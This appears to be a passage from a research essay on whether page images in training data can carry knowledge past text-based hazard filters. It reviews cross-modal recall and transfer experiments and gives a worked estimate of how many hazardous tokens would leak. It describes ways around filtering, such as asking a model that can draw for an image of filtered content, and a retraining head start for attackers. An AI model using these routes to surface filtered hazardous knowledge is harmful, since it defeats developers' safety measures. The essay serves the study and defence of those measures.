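Only transfer can carry knowledge past a text filter to a user who types a question. If a filter has removed every typed page about the pump, a model asked for the torque of the gland bolts can answer only if it learned the torque from a scan. Reading doesn't help because the user hasn't supplied a page, and linking doesn't help because the model has no typed facts to recall.

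Models already read documents well. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) compares seven models on typed text and on pictures of text. The models came much closer to their typed scores with page images from research papers and Wikipedia than with artificially rendered text, and sometimes exceeded their typed scores. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) makes a similar comparison with 1,500 questions in both forms. Models have more trouble with photographs of things. In *TokenSwap* (2026), replacing one word of a question with a picture of the thing it names lowered accuracy by 13.5 points, and further replacements widened the loss to about 20. A control suggested that most of the loss came from difficulty recognising natural objects rather than from using the image pathway itself. Experiments with photographs may therefore underestimate how well models would do with pages of print.

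### From a picture to a fact learned from text

Two studies from 2025 measured linking. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) tested seven vision-language models with pictures of everyday things, dishes, landmarks and handwritten digits. Each question had two versions. One named the subject in text, such as Stonehenge, and came with a meaningless image, for example random pixels. The other came with a photograph of Stonehenge and didn't name it.

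The team kept a question only if the model could name the subject of the photograph and could answer correctly given both the photograph and the name. They dropped questions that the model could answer without either. On average, 792 questions remained for each model and set of pictures. The models answered 84.70% correctly when the text named the subject and 42.05% when only the photograph identified it. With digits, where a question might ask for the pictured digit plus 17, the scores were 98.66% and 31.28%. The selection favours the typed version, since the model had already answered every question correctly with the name in its prompt, but that can't explain why it failed to add 17 to a digit it had identified.

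*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 14 models recalled facts from pictures and from typed names, using the underlying text model for the typed names where there was one. The researchers drew from 15,000 questions about Wikipedia images, discarded those where the model misidentified the subject, and stopped at 1,000 valid questions per model. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of them.

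| Model | Name typed | Picture only | Picture only, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 18 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 28 |
| Pixtral Large | 68 | 56 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46 | 46 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 53 | 56 |

Reasoning also raised the scores for typed names, by one to seven points.

The team traced the problem to timing inside the model. When a text model processes a name, its early layers look up facts about it. The LLaVA models, which attach a vision encoder to a finished text model, recognise the subject of a picture only in the middle layers, after the lookup. To check this, the researchers copied the output of the text model's early layers into the LLaVA models, which closed 35% of the gap on average, compared with 16% when they copied it to random positions. Gemma 3, which trained on images and text from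 the start, recognises pictures early enough to use the normal lookup. So does Qwen2.5-VL, which the team thinks benefited from very long training on mixed data.

Both studies test whether a model can use a picture in the prompt to recall a fact it learned from text, but a leak would require it to answer a typed question with a fact it learned from a picture. Neither team trained a model on new pictures, so their results can't show whether that happens. The results do suggest that it might if a model turns pictured words into much the same early representations as typed words, because training on a page image might then store its facts where a typed question could retrieve them. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL seem closer to this than the LLaVA models, so poor results from older designs may understate what newer ones can transfer.

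### Facts that a model met only in pictures

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on page images containing invented facts and then asked for those facts in typed questions. Zhang and colleagues report text-only gains on general benchmarks, which can't isolate a single fact.

The closest experiment is in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which used unified models, meaning models that can both write text and draw pictures. The researchers invented 350 facts in seven categories, including the number on a fictional player's jersey and the title of a fictional book. Each fact had about 25 pictures. In training, the model received a request such as "Generate an image of Arvenbrock's jersey" and learned to draw a jersey with the number 10. The number never appeared as text. The researchers then asked, in text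 alone, what number was on the jersey, and also asked the model to draw it again. The table gives the percentage correct, with 50 facts in each category.

| Model | Jersey numbers, typed | Jersey numbers, drawn | Book titles, typed | Book titles, drawn | All seven categories, typed | All seven categories, drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 0 | 4 | 0 | 36 | 8.9 | 31.4 |
| GLM-Omni | 2 | 72 | 0 | 16 | 14.6 | 54.0 |
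| SenseNova-U1 | 0 | 88 | 0 | 78 | 20.0 | 61.1 |

Only SenseNova-U1 beat the 16.0 that guessing would average across the seven categories, mainly on questions about which of two countries is larger. It drew the right jersey number 88% of the time but never typed the right one. Scoring was a little stricter for typed titles, which had to match apart from capitals and punctuation, than for drawn titles, which could have up to three wrong letters. Jersey numbers had to match exactly in both tests, so scoring doesn't explain the gap between drawn and typed numbers.

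Li and colleagues then trained the models on typed questions and answers about half of the facts and tested them on the other half. Even when the training also included responses that combined drawing and answering, all three models scored zero on the jersey numbers and titles they were tested on, though their averages across the seven categories rose to between 17% and 29%. When allowed to draw a picture before answering, GLM-Omni got 36% of the jersey numbers right and SenseNova-U1 got 20%, but scores on titles stayed at zero.

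Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, found the same split. They trained two unified models to draw 600 invented people from their names, then asked multiple-choice questions about features such as hair and eye colour. The portraits were accurate, but the typed answers were barely better than guessing. Training changed only the language part of each model, so the parameters that answer typed questions had stored what the people looked like. Evidently, a model can store a fact in shared parameters and still be unable to give it in text.

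Aerni and colleagues warn that filtering one kind of data can leave a harmful concept available through another kind. A model that learns to draw pages could leak knowledge this way, because a user could type a request for a picture of the pump's torque table and read the answer from it. This doesn't apply to models that take images as input but can't produce them, and drawing a full page of correct small print is much harder than drawing a jersey.

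Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, report the strongest transfer. They trained Gemma 3 4B to name 100 fictional people from 100 photographs of each. The model then named everyone correctly in new photographs and 62% to 68% of them from typed descriptions of their appearance. Versions with 12 and 27 billion parameters did better on both tests, but the ratio between the two scores hardly changed. Unlike the jersey numbers, the names were typed answers during training, so the model had to transfer only the link between a face and a name.

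Wen and colleagues also printed a three-digit number on each photograph and trained the model only to name the person, without mentioning the number. After 100 passes through the data, the model's error on a photograph was often lower with the right number than with someone else's. A statistical test using this difference scored about 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training had left a trace of the number, but the researchers almost never got the model to reveal it, so a person typing questions could not use that trace.

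Models have trouble combining two associations that they learned separately, whether from pictures or text, so pictures aren't always the obstacle. In another test, a model learned to give both a name and a number from a photograph with perfect accuracy. Given only the typed name, it gave the right number 7% of the time. A model that learned both from typed descriptions gave the right number 8% of the time.

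The team improved transfer by training the model to caption other pictures of invented people, but captioning ordinary photographs did not help. Transcribing pages is the equivalent exercise for documents, so a developer who trains a model on millions of harmless pages with transcripts, as Alibaba did for Qwen3-VL, might make it easier for the model to transfer what it learns from pages without transcripts. Nobody seems to have tested this. Removing the knowledge afterwards could also be incomplete. When Wen and colleagues retrained a model on typed descriptions paired with wrong names, it still mostly gave the right names for photographs.

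All these experiments differ from a page leak. Li and colleagues and Aerni and colleagues taught models to draw, which only loosely resembles predicting visual tokens on route (d) and isn't how models learn from images on route (c). Wen and colleagues used photographs, with either typed answers or a number irrelevant to the task. The pictures contained at most a few printed words, not sentences that explain a fact in context, and every team fine-tuned a finished model instead of adding pages to pretraining. A better test would print invented facts in ordinary prose on page images, vary the number of pages per fact, and compare the result with a model trained on the same pages as text.

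### How often a model must meet a fact

Even if transfer works, premise 5 requires enough leaked text for the model to learn from. For typed text, researchers have measured how much is enough by counting exposures, the number of times a fact appears in training. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports adding invented facts to the pretraining data of 360-million-parameter models. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The paper cites an earlier experiment on artificial data in which 1,000 exposures produced nearly perfect recall.

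Studies of natural text report slower learning, perhaps because they count every mention of a subject, including mentions that don't state the fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) notes that models don't learn facts in isolation, and that related facts can give a model enough information for an educated guess. A model that has learned general biology from permitted text may therefore need fewer leaked pages than the exposure counts suggest.

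Models generally recall frequent facts better, and *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a fact's frequency in the training data strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. But *LMEnt* (2025), which follows a model with one billion parameters through pretraining, reports that the model learned 8% of the facts that appeared one to ten times in a stretch of training. The same model forgot some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times.

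These models are very small by current standards. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models memorised more, so a leading model probably needs fewer exposures. Still, it is unlikely to retain a torque value that appears once in one scanned manual, and much more likely to retain a standard laboratory method that dozens of scanned textbooks describe.

### A worked estimate of the leak

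Suppose a corpus has a trillion tokens of text and a hazard filter removes 1% of them, or 10 billion. The developer also trains on page images whose words, if someone transcribed them, would come to 5% as much text, or 50 billion tokens. If 1% of those are also hazardous, the images bring back

10¹² × 0.05 × 0.01 = 500 million tokens.

That is a twentieth of what the filter removed. At Foppiano's average of 4,100 tokens per file, 50 billion tokens would be about 12 million PDFs. The seven million PDFs used for Qwen3-VL would hold about 29 billion tokens, although its developer had transcripts it could check. Docmatix is far smaller, with about 720 million tokens in its 2.4 million page images at roughly 300 tokens a page. One percent of that is about seven million tokens.

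The 1% rate may be too low for scientific pages. O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter removed about 5% of documents from a final training phase rich in academic papers. At that rate, a similar filter might remove about four billion of the roughly 80 billion tokens of text in Zhang and colleagues' PDFs.

The 500 million figure also assumes that nobody screens the images, that every flag is correct, and that a model learns as much from words in images as from typed ones. The next table relaxes these assumptions in turn.

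| Assumption added | Equivalent amount of typed hazardous text |
|---|---|
| None | 500 million tokens |
| Half of the flagged text is harmless | 250 million |
| The model learns a tenth as much from pictured words | 25 million |
| The developer screens 90% of the page images | 2.5 million |

The second row uses a false-alarm rate in the range O'Brien and colleagues measured for their word list. The factor of a tenth is a guess, and the experiments with jersey numbers and book titles would support a lower factor.

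A twentieth of the text could still carry much more than a twentieth of the knowledge. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of exposures, as it roughly did in the experiment with invented facts, the first few exposures teach the most. Suppose learning is proportional to ln(1 + n) for n exposures. For a fact that appears 1,000 times in the unfiltered text and 50 times in the page images, the images then provide ln 51 / ln 1,001, or 57% of the learning. For a fact that appears 20 times in the text and once in the images, the share is 23%. With the tenfold discount for pictured words, the more common fact's share drops to 26%. These percentages depend on a curve from one small model, but they show why widely repeated knowledge is the most likely to leak.

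### Thinly spread pages and concentrated retraining

In the published retraining test, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models stayed below the unfiltered baseline after training on about 305 million tokens of proxy papers. The estimated leak is larger, at 500 million tokens, but the two numbers measure different things.

In the retraining test, every step contained about 30,500 tokens on the subject. In the worked example, only about one token in 2,100 is hazardous, counting the page images. If pretraining used steps of the same size, about one step in 20 would contain a hazardous page of 300 tokens. Between such pages, the model trains on unrelated text and may forget some of what it learned. *LMEnt* reports that models learn and forget facts throughout pretraining and that they learned the most in the last stretch. Hazardous pages in late fine-tuning data, such as sets of questions about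 documents, could therefore teach the model more than the same pages early in training.

The retraining data also closely matched the test, whereas leaked pages would cover a subject less evenly and include many documents that wouldn't help an attacker.

Other differences make thinly spread text more dangerous than the comparison suggests. Only about 150 million of the 305 million tokens were distinct, because the models went through the papers twice, while leaked pages could be more varied. Variety helped in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy fell after 25 passes when they reused one photograph per person but kept improving when they used a new photograph on each pass. Text that enters during pretraining also reaches the model while it is still building its general knowledge. Rathi and Radford's test with randomly flipped labels suggests that small amounts of leftover text can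 matter, although their tokens were typed.

For models with published parameters, knowledge from images might matter even if it never appears in a typed answer. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta, describes models trained on computer-drawn scenes of coloured shapes. The researchers removed one concept, such as a colour, from all the question-answering exercises but kept it in the drawing exercises. The models couldn't answer questions about that colour. But when further training included it, they learned to answer much faster than models that had never seen it, and their accuracy averaged 0.13 to 0.27 higher over the 2,000 steps. An attacker who retrains a filtered model could get a similar head start if the model had trained on page images. This extrapolates a long way from colours and shapes, but a developer who tests only typed questions would miss the effect.

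### Duplicates and harmless text

If scans mostly repeat text that the developer already has in typed form, they add no unwanted knowledge where the typed copy passed the filter, but they restore the text where the filter removed it. Duplication still reduces the effective size of the leak, because ten scans of one textbook hold no more facts than one. But Idahl and colleagues found near-copies of only a small share of their German university PDFs in other corpora, so duplicates may not make up most of the pixel-only text.

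Another reply, which is better supported, is that most of this text is harmless. The largest scanned collections consist of old books, forms, notices and newspapers. Even the filter's examples are mostly fairly harmless proxy knowledge. The details most useful to someone with bad intentions, such as quantities and temperatures, are the kind of short, arbitrary facts that transferred worst in the experiments. Knowledge that many documents share is easier to learn, but it is also more likely to remain in the typed text after filtering, whatever the developer does with images.

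A developer could measure most of these quantities instead of guessing. Transcribing a random sample of 100,000 page images would cost about $19 at olmOCR's price. The developer could then run the hazard filter on the transcripts to see how much of the text it flags, and have a person check a few hundred of the flagged pages to see how many are really hazardous. This would replace the assumed 1% with a figure for the developer's own data, though it wouldn't measure how much a model learns from the pages.
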